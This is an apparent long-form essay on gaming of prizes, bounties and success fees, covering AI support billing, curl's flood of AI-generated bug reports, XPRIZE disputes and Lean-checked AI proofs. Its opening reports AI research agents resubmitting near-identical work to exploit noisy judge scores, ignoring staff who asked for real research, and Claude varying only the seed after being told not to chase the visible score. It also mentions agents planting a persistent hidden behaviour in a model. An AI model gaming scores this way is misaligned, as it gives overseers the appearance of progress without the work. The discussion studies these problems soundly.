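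In one run, the agents had to gather evidence for a claim about the AI safety community and write a blog post, which other AI models would judge. The agents soon found that the judges' scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same post to get a high score by chance. After about 150 submissions, the text had barely changed. The staff asked for proper research, but the agents kept to their original instruction to maximise the score. In a second attempt at the task, one agent restarted with no memory of the contest and began collecting real data. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

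The task may have encouraged this behaviour, since it required evidence on one side only. But agents also exploited random noise to raise their scores in a run with a much more objective test. The score rose steadily throughout that run, and the researcher in charge had thought it went well.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once, so they invented harder tests of their own and used those to find a method that worked. A repeat of the run went much the same way. Arcadia's staff think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. Two runs of one task cannot establish that, but Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict the same of workers who like their work and have no bonus to distract them.

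A reader of Arcadia's account had allowed Claude 20 submissions, told it that only a hidden final test mattered, and warned it not to tailor its work to the visible score. Even so, Claude's last 13 submissions used the same method, changing only the random seed.

### What a score of 0.97 is worth

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes can be graded. The evidence supports this conclusion for finding promising methods. Their agents beat a serious human effort at the cost of a few weeks of a researcher's time, and the best method worked on two kinds of data that the agents had not designed it for. The August results are better still, because they held up on tests that were not used in the search. Wen and colleagues also say that checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have, and paying by result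 requires quick checking.

The score alone is much less convincing. Suppose a funder had offered $100,000 for the first PGR above 0.9 on the chat data. The agents would have won it at a cost of $18,000, and the funder would have owned a good method for that data. Nobody could have told from a score of 0.97 that the method would do almost as well on mathematics and half as well on code, or whether it would help a commercial model at all. If the funder had chosen the mathematics data instead, the same prize might have gone to an agent that always picked the most common answer. People told these cases apart afterwards by trying the methods elsewhere and reading how they worked.

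That work gets harder as problems become less well defined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. Experts can agree on whether a crisp task has been done correctly. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and an agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in AI safety the first sign might be that a company has released a dangerous system.

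Bowkis and colleagues also argue that many good results taken together can mislead. If ten safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the tests share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. This is a concern for the August study, in which Claude models did the research, approved the methods, carried out the Petri audits, judged them and looked for cheating. Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that AI judges favoured agents from their own model family, which is slightly reassuring, but models can share a blind spot without favouring each other.

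Anthropic hopes that progress on problems with clear scores will help with problems that lack them. If the agents found a general way for weak teachers to train strong students, people could use it to train agents on research that nobody knows how to score. Bowkis and colleagues answer that somebody would still have to predict whether the training had worked on tasks that nobody can check directly. Neither experiment settles this, because Anthropic deliberately chose problems with scores. Wen and colleagues themselves expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce methods that people cannot easily verify.

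## How prizes, bounties and success fees are gamed

The research agents in those experiments gained nothing from a higher score. But when money depends on the result, the seller, the entrants and even the funder can gain by manipulating the terms, and each has a chance to do so between the announcement and the payout.

### Counting silence as success

When AI companies charge by result, it is mostly for customer support, so support contracts show how sellers define a result when they write the definition themselves. The buyer wants its customers' problems solved, but many customers never say whether an answer helped, and sellers generally count that silence as a success.

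Under Fin's terms, a customer who replies "Ok thanks" has confirmed a resolution, which costs the buyer $0.99. A customer who gets an answer and then writes nothing for 24 hours counts as an "assumed resolution" at the same price. Fin says this includes people who leave in frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and passes them to a person. Fin cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period.

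Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin, charges $2 per resolution. Its launch announcement promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". But under the detailed rules, Salesforce bills for a resolution if the customer exchanges at least two turns of messages with the software and then lets the session run out without complaining or asking for a person, even if they leave unhappy. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* quotes a Salesforce executive as saying that the company has "no visibility into why" a customer closes a browser tab.

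Zendesk introduced stricter terms in May 2026. It waits three days, then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the customer got what they needed. Conversations that fail this check do not count against the buyer's paid allowance.

| Seller | How long a silence has to last | What prevents or cancels the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | 24 hours | The customer asks for more help, or returns to the same conversation |
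| Salesforce | 2 hours by message, 10 minutes by voice | The customer complains or asks for a person |
| Zendesk | 72 hours | The customer asks for more help, or a language model finds the problem unsolved |

Suppose a shop has 1,000 support conversations in a month. The software solves 600 problems, 100 customers give up silently, and 300 ask for a person. At Fin's price, the shop pays $693 for 700 resolutions, or about $1.16 for each problem solved. If the seller then made it harder to reach a person and 50 of the 300 gave up, its income would rise by $49.50 and its advertised resolution rate would rise from 70 to 75 percent, even though the software had solved no more problems.

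Fin's terms also reward guessing. Fin charges $0.99 if the software guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing if the customer leaves after a clarifying question. A seller could therefore profit by training its software to guess. However, the users who discuss Fin's billing describe miscounted cases, not a deliberate design.

The miscounting may also be small. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) asked how often people leave Fin's chat and then email or phone instead, which does not cancel the charge. Nobody who replied had measured it. One user, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful where the customer was still struggling, which amounts to a few dollars at 99 cents each. This is one anonymous report, and evidueMaker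 was thinking of selling an audit tool, but it suggests that an imperfect definition can be good enough when each result is cheap and most are genuine.

The definition works even less well when the software takes actions as well as answering questions. Another user pointed out that a customer may leave happy after reading that a refund is on its way, even if the software never issued one. A language model that reads only the conversation would also pass that case, so somebody has to check the payment records to see whether the refund was issued.

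AI makes this kind of gaming easier to do and easier to detect. An AI support agent can close thousands of doubtful cases, but a program can also read every transcript and match customers across email, phone and chat. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions as more software companies adopt such prices. Research contracts could have the same fault. If the foundation counted a catalyst as successful because no factory had complained within a month, it would pay for catalysts that factories had quietly stopped using.

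### A flood of reports at curl

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain perhaps 30 billion copies of it. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each real security flaw they reported. The goal was safer software, and the proxy was a flaw that the project's small team of maintainers had confirmed, but people who sent wrong reports lost almost nothing.

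The curl bug bounty worked well for years, paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, a modest price for such widely used software. But the share of reports that described real flaws fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026). The maintainers used to examine six or seven reports to find one flaw, and now they had to examine at least 20. Many of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, long and confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist.

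In a talk reported by LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg described several defences he had tried. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against an entry fee, partly because it would have put off some people with real flaws to report. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

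After the bounty ended, the number of reports fell at first. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the platform it had used for the bounty, but without offering money. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem from then on. Almost every report still involved AI, but 15 to 16 percent identified real vulnerabilities, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Reports also arrived at about twice the 2025 rate.

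The reports curl received improved after it stopped paying bounties, but AI models seem to have improved at about the same time, so the end of the bounty may not be the reason. When somebody asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Money also cannot fully explain the earlier flood of reports, because Ruby, Node.js and Rails paid bounties too, and the volume of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. Stenberg still suspects that money was a big part of the explanation, which is plausible.

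The reports had improved, and the number per real flaw was back to normal, but the maintainers still had more work than before. By May they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg, in *The pressure*, describes spending almost all of his working time on them. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could finally review new features and fix the documentation. He did not know of any harm from the pause, but could not yet rule it out.

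The flood of reports resumed afterwards. According to Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was among the worst in years and could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's scanning tool and reported it even though no bounty was on offer. This is some evidence that curl did not need to pay for its most important reports, although an AI company gets publicity from finding such a flaw and can afford to look for it.

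In 2025 curl's maintainers wasted time on reported flaws that did not exist. In 2026 curl became safer, but security work displaced most other improvements and exhausted the people doing it. AI has made it much easier to submit an entry, but bad entries have not become correspondingly easy to reject, because a person still has to assess each report. A machine can do the first check on proposed changes to curl's code, and slop had not been a problem there when the bounty ended. About 200 automated jobs test each change before a maintainer needs to look at it.

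The flood also affected projects other than curl. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies, had paid the rewards for curl and several other projects. It stopped taking new submissions in 2026, and according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI was changing the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Until then, 80 percent of the fund's payouts had been for finding flaws. Node.js had not seen its reports rise as curl's had, but it then paused its own bounty because, as Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains, the money from the fund had stopped.

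### Working to the criteria

An entrant can also game a payment by doing real work that fits the criteria better than it serves the goal. In December 2020 the XPRIZE foundation launched Feed the Next Billion, a competition to make substitutes for chicken breasts and fish fillets that could rival the originals. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* quotes a contestant who said that many teams had diverted resources into a product for the competition instead of one ready to sell. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could make the food less pleasant to eat.

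The judges assessed taste along with nutrition, texture, cost, versatility and environmental impact, and one judge said that the tension between the criteria was a core part of the challenge. This was a broader measure than most prizes use. But a shopper might gladly accept a little less protein for a better taste, and a team that had to meet the protein requirement couldn't make that trade. The contestant was angry about the outcome and may have exaggerated. If the account is right, though, the requirement diverted development work from making food that people would buy, without anyone having to cheat.

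Some reports to curl describe flaws that barely qualify as vulnerabilities. In the posts collected with *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg describes "crazy combos", combinations of settings found by an AI model that technically make curl misbehave. Hardly anyone would ever use them, so fixing them protects almost nobody. But the project cannot ignore a minor vulnerability, because someone else can have it entered in the public catalogue of security flaws. Since 26 October 2026 curl has handled less serious flaws in public, partly so that more people can share the work. People are no longer paid for these reports, so they presumably submit them for the credit.

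When a bounty pays by severity, a reporter also has a reason to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. The Internet Bug Bounty used to pay $1,843 for a medium flaw and $9,250 for a critical one. Stenberg said in his talk that people label every report critical.

Anyone paid by the number of results can earn more by splitting one result into several. Suppose a programmer copies one mistake into five places. A researcher who finds the pattern could file one report, or file five and hope for five rewards. The project's maintainers learn the same thing either way, but if they get five reports, they have four more to read and may fix the copies separately without noticing what they have in common.

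Withholding a report of a flaw pays if the reward is likely to rise. Someone who could collect $1,000 today or $2,000 in six months gains on average by waiting if the chance of someone else reporting it first is below one half. Users stay exposed meanwhile. Brunt and colleagues could not rule out that inventors of farm machinery had held back finished ideas until a prize was offered. AI probably makes waiting less attractive, because a rival with the same model may soon find the same flaw. Stenberg already sees detailed duplicate reports that people working by hand would be unlikely to produce.

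The table gives a rough judgement of how AI affects each of these moves. The examples of splitting and withholding are hypothetical and illustrate the incentive.

| Move | Does AI make it cheaper? | Does AI make it easier to detect? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Yes, an agent can try many problems and keep the easy ones | Only if the funder can see which ones it dropped |
| Aiming just above the threshold | Yes, an agent can try many small variations | Partly, since a program can run extra tests around the threshold |
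| Exaggerating a result | Yes, a model can write a convincing case for almost anything | Yes, if the claim comes with code that someone can run |
| Splitting one result into several | Yes, writing each report takes minutes | Yes, a model can group reports with the same cause |
| Withholding a result | No, because rivals may find it sooner | Hardly, since the evidence is in the entrant's own files |

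### Credit for someone else's work

A claimant may also be paid for a genuine result that someone else produced. Fin charges for a resolution if the customer received an answer from the software and did not ask for more help, even if a human colleague joined the conversation. Suppose Fin explains how to reset a router but leaves out a step. An employee supplies the missing step, and the satisfied customer says nothing more. The business owes $0.99 for the resolution, in addition to paying for the employee's time.

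Intercom had told customers at an event that a colleague's reply would prevent the charge. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, by bosbeest, questioned the rule and asked why anyone would write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the problem. Intercom then corrected its statement but kept the rule, so a colleague's reply does not prevent the charge. The buyer loses a little money and a reliable record of what the software can do alone, which it would need when deciding how many staff to keep. Charges for chats in which a colleague replied are easy to detect, with or without AI, because the transcript shows who wrote each message.

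It is much harder to know what would have happened without the software. A consultant on Intercom's forum said that at one busy software company, more than half of support cases came from user errors or people not wanting to read the documentation. Some of those people would have found the answer themselves if nobody had replied. Fin charges for those cases too, much as the Work Programme paid for jobs that people would have found anyway.

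A model cannot tell from a transcript whether the result would have happened anyway. A company with thousands of conversations could find out by switching the software off for a random tenth of its customers and comparing the groups. A funder who pays for one catalyst cannot do the same, because there is only one discovery. AI makes the problem worse in research by shortening the time others would need to reach the same result. A team that finds a catalyst in March might deserve much less credit if three rivals with the same model would have found it by May.

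Entrants can also build on other people's work without sharing the reward. Whenever curl announces a fix, Stenberg says, an "army" of researchers give it to their AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. This work is useful, and curl now pays for none of it. But under a bounty, the second researcher might collect a full reward for a flaw that the first one's report had nearly pointed to. The first researcher would then have a reason to delay reporting a flaw until they had searched the surrounding code. AI makes these follow-up searches easy, although the dates of the two reports make the practice visible. Disputes over credit have also followed AI proofs in mathematics.

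### When the funder changes the terms

The funder usually writes the rules and chooses the judges, so it has some of the best opportunities to game a payment. ASPIRE, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council, sponsored the Feed the Next Billion competition and offered grand prizes of $7 million, $2 million and $1 million. Partway through, a new rule gave ASPIRE a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' future investments and licensing deals. A company raising money would have had to wait up to three months while ASPIRE decided whether to take part.

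Contestants argued that no company that had or wanted venture capital could realistically accept the rule. Several left in early 2023, including Eat Just and Wild Type, two of the better-known companies in the field. The rule therefore drove out some of the teams most able to bring a product to market. Those that stayed had already spent up to two years on the competition, so they were in much the same position as Kremer's vaccine company, which cannot recover its costs when the buyer starts to bargain.

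Six teams reached the final in July 2024. In September XPRIZE told them nobody had won. Four of them replied in a joint statement that, under the rules, the grand prizes went to the three highest-scoring teams, provided they had met all the pass-or-fail criteria. One participant said every team had met them. A judge, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, said no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score.

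Both accounts could be true if the judges applied a minimum standard that the teams had never seen. XPRIZE pointed out that the small print gave its independent judges sole discretion and did not guarantee an award. It may well have been within its rights, and a judge who believed that no product was good enough had an honest reason to refuse. One industry source suspected that the sponsor found none of the products worth investing in, but admitted that this was speculation. XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* adds that teams had received $3 million at the semifinals.

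Still, if judges have the discretion to award nothing, the sponsor has to offer a larger prize to attract the same effort. Six equally good finalists competing for $10 million would each expect about $1.67 million. If they thought there was a 30 percent chance that the judges would award nothing, they would each expect only $1.17 million, and the sponsor would have to offer about $14.3 million to make up the difference. One contestant said that they would now encourage other teams not to take part, so this dispute may also raise the amount that future sponsors have to offer.

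The Justin Sun Prize announced winners before settling what most of them would win. Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, created the prize for mathematicians who solve long-standing problems with AI. Its publicity mentioned a million dollars, but according to Protos' *Winners of the Justin Sun Prize named… but still no prize*, that sum applied to only seven "pinnacle problems" out of more than a thousand. A committee would decide the other amounts, but the prize's website did not name its members or explain how they would choose. Within weeks, three people had been credited with solving six problems, and it was still unclear what they would receive or when.

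Sun had not necessarily broken a promise, since the site had not promised a particular sum for the ordinary problems. But the sponsor could get publicity from a million-dollar prize and a list of winners before committing to most of the payments. The main advantage of announcing a prize in advance is that it guides people to the problems that matter. This prize gave little guidance, because mathematicians choosing a problem could not tell whether a solution was worth $100 or $100,000.

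AI can produce more valid claims than a sponsor budgeted for, which gives even a well-meaning sponsor a reason to change the terms. In May 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty cut its reward for a medium flaw from $1,843 to $297, and for a critical one from $9,250 to $2,257. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reports that at least one researcher who had filed a flaw months earlier received the new rate. The fund's delay cost the researcher $1,546. Anyone can detect such a cut by comparing the old and new terms, but by then the researcher has already handed over the flaw.

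The code-hosting platform GitHub faced a similar surge and handled it better. It cut its public rewards by at least half from 27 July 2026, but reports submitted before then stayed under the old terms, even if GitHub had not yet looked at them, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

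## Mathematics, where the result can be checked exactly

Bounties and success fees are troublesome largely because it is costly to tell a real result from a false one. In mathematics a computer can now do this very cheaply, so it should be the easiest field in which to pay by result. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, had offered $1 million for each of these problems since 2000. A computer has checked both proofs, but by early December nobody had received a prize for either, and some leading mathematicians doubted that the proofs had given them what they wanted.

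### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone writes that statement, with "even" defined as twice some whole number. Then they write the proof, which is that the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, and 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier theorem.

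The result of a Lean check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. In the ten-team example, passing 5 percent of bad entries became a serious problem once cheap AI increased their number. Lean almost never passes a wrong proof, and a check costs little more than the computing time, so a sponsor could receive a million entries without hiring anyone to read them.

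The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The Riemann proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, was checked with several kernels. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 of its modules passed, and a separate kernel written in Rust also accepted it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. People also ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The Lean community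 certified the proof on 21 November, a day after Alpöge released it.

Lean's kernel guarantees only that the statement in the file follows from the axioms in the file. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ways to exploit this, such as declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "proving" it in one line, or using the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step. Both are easy to catch because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes. The main theorems in Alpöge's files assume only Lean's three standard axioms. It is harder to be sure that the statement in the file is the one people care about, because a person has to read it and decide.

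### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a programmer mistakenly defines "prime" to include every whole number above zero. Under this definition, the conjecture has a one-line proof, because any even number *n* is 1 + (*n* − 1). Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with real primes. An AI agent told to prove the statement would probably find the proof quickly, since it is much easier than the real problem.

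Something similar seems to have happened in May 2025. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) told the Lean community's forum about a complete formal proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later another user replied, quoting a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, a "stub", meaning a placeholder. A theorem about a placeholder has no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis, even if Lean accepts it. A sponsor who let entrants write their own statements and paid automatically whenever Lean accepted a file would have had no expert to notice that comment.

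The obvious protection is to have someone else write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works this way. People review each problem, and a program called comparator then checks the solutions. The Riemann hypothesis had the same protection, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, more than a year before there was a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's version. To know what Alpöge had proved, the people checking it had to read only a short statement and the definitions behind it, rather than 17 million lines.

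With Navier–Stokes, the doubtful wording was in the original English. The official problem allows four answers. Under A and B, a fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, the motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI proved C and D. Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reports that most experts usually leave the force out when stating the problem because they assumed it made no difference. But proving C does not disprove A, because a fluid's motion might break down under exactly the right push and still stay smooth without one.

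OpenAI therefore solved the prize problem as written, but not the version that many experts had in mind. The solution was legitimate, since the official text includes the force, and two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing ways to use it. Still, OpenAI had assigned different groups of agents to all the versions of the problem, and a search that broad is likely to find whichever version is easiest. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the breakdown of a fluid with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

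### A prize smaller than the computing bill

OpenAI's agents used millions of dollars' worth of computing power on Navier–Stokes in a few days, according to Stuff South Africa (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough check. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem overall. The model is not for sale, but at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $3.25 million. The whole effort, including work on other famous problems, took about 300 billion tokens, or $7.5 million at the same price.

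A company that spends $3.25 million to win a $1 million prize loses $2.25 million even if it is certain to succeed. With an even chance of success, it would need a prize of $6.5 million to break even on average. The prize money therefore cannot explain the attempt, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. It said it wanted to test a new model and inform the world about the pace of AI progress.

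The money matters even less compared with what these companies are worth. Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market in the week of the Riemann announcement, according to Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. A million dollars is about 0.001% of that. The publicity could have been worth far more, although nothing suggests that the company planned the timing. Alpöge found the proof on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether it was all right to announce it.

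The Clay prizes were never mainly about money for human mathematicians either. Arthur Jaffe, who helped create them, told Harvard Magazine that a solver's name would be in the books in 500 years, and that most mathematicians care much more about that than about the money. In this respect the prizes resemble the Royal Agricultural Society's medals. By choosing seven problems and publishing an official description of each, the Clay institute showed everyone which results would impress people. AI companies responded to that list as mathematicians had, but with much larger budgets.

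A sponsor with a famous problem may not have to pay for the computing, because a company may cover it in return for the attention. A funder who needs an obscure theorem, perhaps one that would help to verify a piece of software, cannot expect the same subsidy. It would have to offer enough to cover the computing and the risk of failure.

### Who should receive the Riemann prize

Lean checked the Riemann proof in a day, but awarding the prize will take years. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider how many articles, books and conferences discuss the solution. If satisfied, the institute can appoint a committee to examine the solution in detail.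 By early December no journal had published a complete, human-readable account of the proof, so nobody can receive the Riemann prize before December 2028.

The rules date from 2018 and do not mention AI. They allow the institute to pay one person, or to divide a prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge had not mastered. Alpöge's role seems closer to that of a supervisor whose student has the decisive idea than to that of a mathematician using a very good calculator. But Claude cannot own a million dollars. Anthropic, which built Claude, can, but it did not direct the research in the way Alpöge did.

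The institute had not yet decided in early December. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The institute may also have another claim to consider. GeekWeek's *Odkrycie za milion dolarów. Model Claude wyprzedził matematyków* (2026) reports that two researchers released a conventional 940-page proof at about the same time, after 12 years of work. That proof is far shorter than Alpöge's 17 million lines, but checking it will take much longer because people have to read it.

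The institute has reserved sole discretion over all of this and does not have to explain its decisions. That would be a serious fault in a prize meant to attract investment, as the contestants in the food competition found, but it matters less here because hardly anybody was relying on the money.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The argument over Navier–Stokes is about whose ideas OpenAI's agents used. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, in which a carefully chosen outside force makes the equations break down. About a year before the announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity, began working on the method using AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 August they showed that it worked for the Euler equations, a simpler, frictionless version of Navier–Stokes. They were still preparing to publish when rumours began to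 spread.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI used the same unusual method after hearing about the pair's progress. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports his account that OpenAI said the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI suggested a paper omitting Alpöge's name.

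OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort on 1 September, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also points out that its agents solved a version of the Euler problem without an outside force, and acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the version with an outside force. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, disputes the claim about Alpöge's name. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that the pair's work had not influenced OpenAI's, although the company's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

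It is unclear from the public evidence whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI. But even the rumour was useful, because it was a sign to a company with enough computing power that it was time to try. OpenAI needed four days, while a mathematician who hears such a rumour may need years to catch up. This gives researchers a stronger reason to keep promising work secret, even from the AI tools they use.

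Lean cannot determine who deserves credit, because a proof built on somebody else's idea is just as correct. Under the Clay rules, the institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone published earlier, and it may give the earlier author a share of the prize. That seems to describe Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa well, but Buckmaster and Alpöge less well, since they made their Euler result public only the night before OpenAI's announcement, when OpenAI already had its proof. OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize does not prevent an award to any of them, because the institute does not take applications.

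### Proof without understanding

For most of history, proving a hard theorem required understanding a good deal of mathematics, and checking the proof required following the argument. So when a new proof appeared, at least a few people understood something new. Anyone who paid for proofs got the understanding as well, so they had little reason to ask which of the two they wanted.

Many mathematicians say their goal is understanding. In a 1994 essay, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians were not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought they should judge their success by whether their work helped people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal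 made the same point in a joint letter. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that the race to solve famous problems could do lasting harm.

The Riemann proof is the clearest case so far of research meeting the measure, a proof, without achieving the goal of understanding. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, was very excited that somebody had solved the problem, but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. That includes Alpöge, who warned in a footnote that parts of the published summary "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Terence Tao, who signed the letter,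 said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it and compared the method to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren.

Failed attempts can also be valuable. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. The attempt failed, but Gowers discovered a general pattern in the differences between successive powers and learned a lot. People may make fewer such attempts at a problem that an AI system has already solved, though Fermat's theorem still fascinates children three decades after its proof.

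The best reply is that a true theorem can be useful before anyone understands it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* points out that mathematicians have proved a great many results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Those results no longer rest on an unproved assumption. For example, in 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee of a correct answer depended on a generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so the guarantee now holds, and it would be no stronger if Alpöge understood every line of the proof. The practical gain is modest, because a slower test with a full guarantee has existed since 2002.

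An answer without an explanation is worth more when people were unsure what the answer would be. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it changed few beliefs, and mathematicians were hoping for the explanation. They learned more from the answer alone with Navier–Stokes, because they did not know which way it would go. In other cases the explanation hardly matters. Lean's developers originally built it to check that software works as intended, and someone who needs to know that a pacemaker's program will never freeze does not need a proof that gives insight.

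Understanding may also come later. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted a guide to the methods in the Riemann proof, and Alpöge has promised a proper account. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells students that the goal is understanding, but he defended Alpöge for releasing the proof and wrote that "the work on RH can begin". A proof is surely easier to explain once it exists. But whoever spends two years making the argument clear will get much less fame than Alpöge got in a day. The Clay rules offset this slightly, because anyone who wants the million dollars has to produce a paper that referees can follow and then wait for other mathematicians to absorb it.

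Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion piece, argues for giving less weight to the volume of results and more to human judgement about which questions and answers matter. A sponsor who wants understanding could try to check for it directly, for example by asking every entrant for a video explaining the proof. A video is easy to make and harder to fake than good prose, although an entrant could read out a model-written explanation, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The sponsor could also limit how many proofs each person may enter, but that would not limit how many people enter.

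## Payment designs that keep the measure closer to the goal

Few research problems have a checker as reliable as Lean. A funder without such a checker can improve its measure or tie less money to it. The catalyst foundation, which offered $1 million for a yield of 80 percent in a one-hour laboratory test, could do both, though every remedy has drawbacks.

### Testing again before paying

Before paying, the foundation could have a different laboratory repeat the reaction with a second batch of ingredients that had been kept secret. This removes most of the effect of luck. In the earlier example of 1,000 random catalysts with normally distributed errors, the winner scored 4.58 on average but had an average true value of 2.29. A second test of that winner would average 2.29, because the new error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

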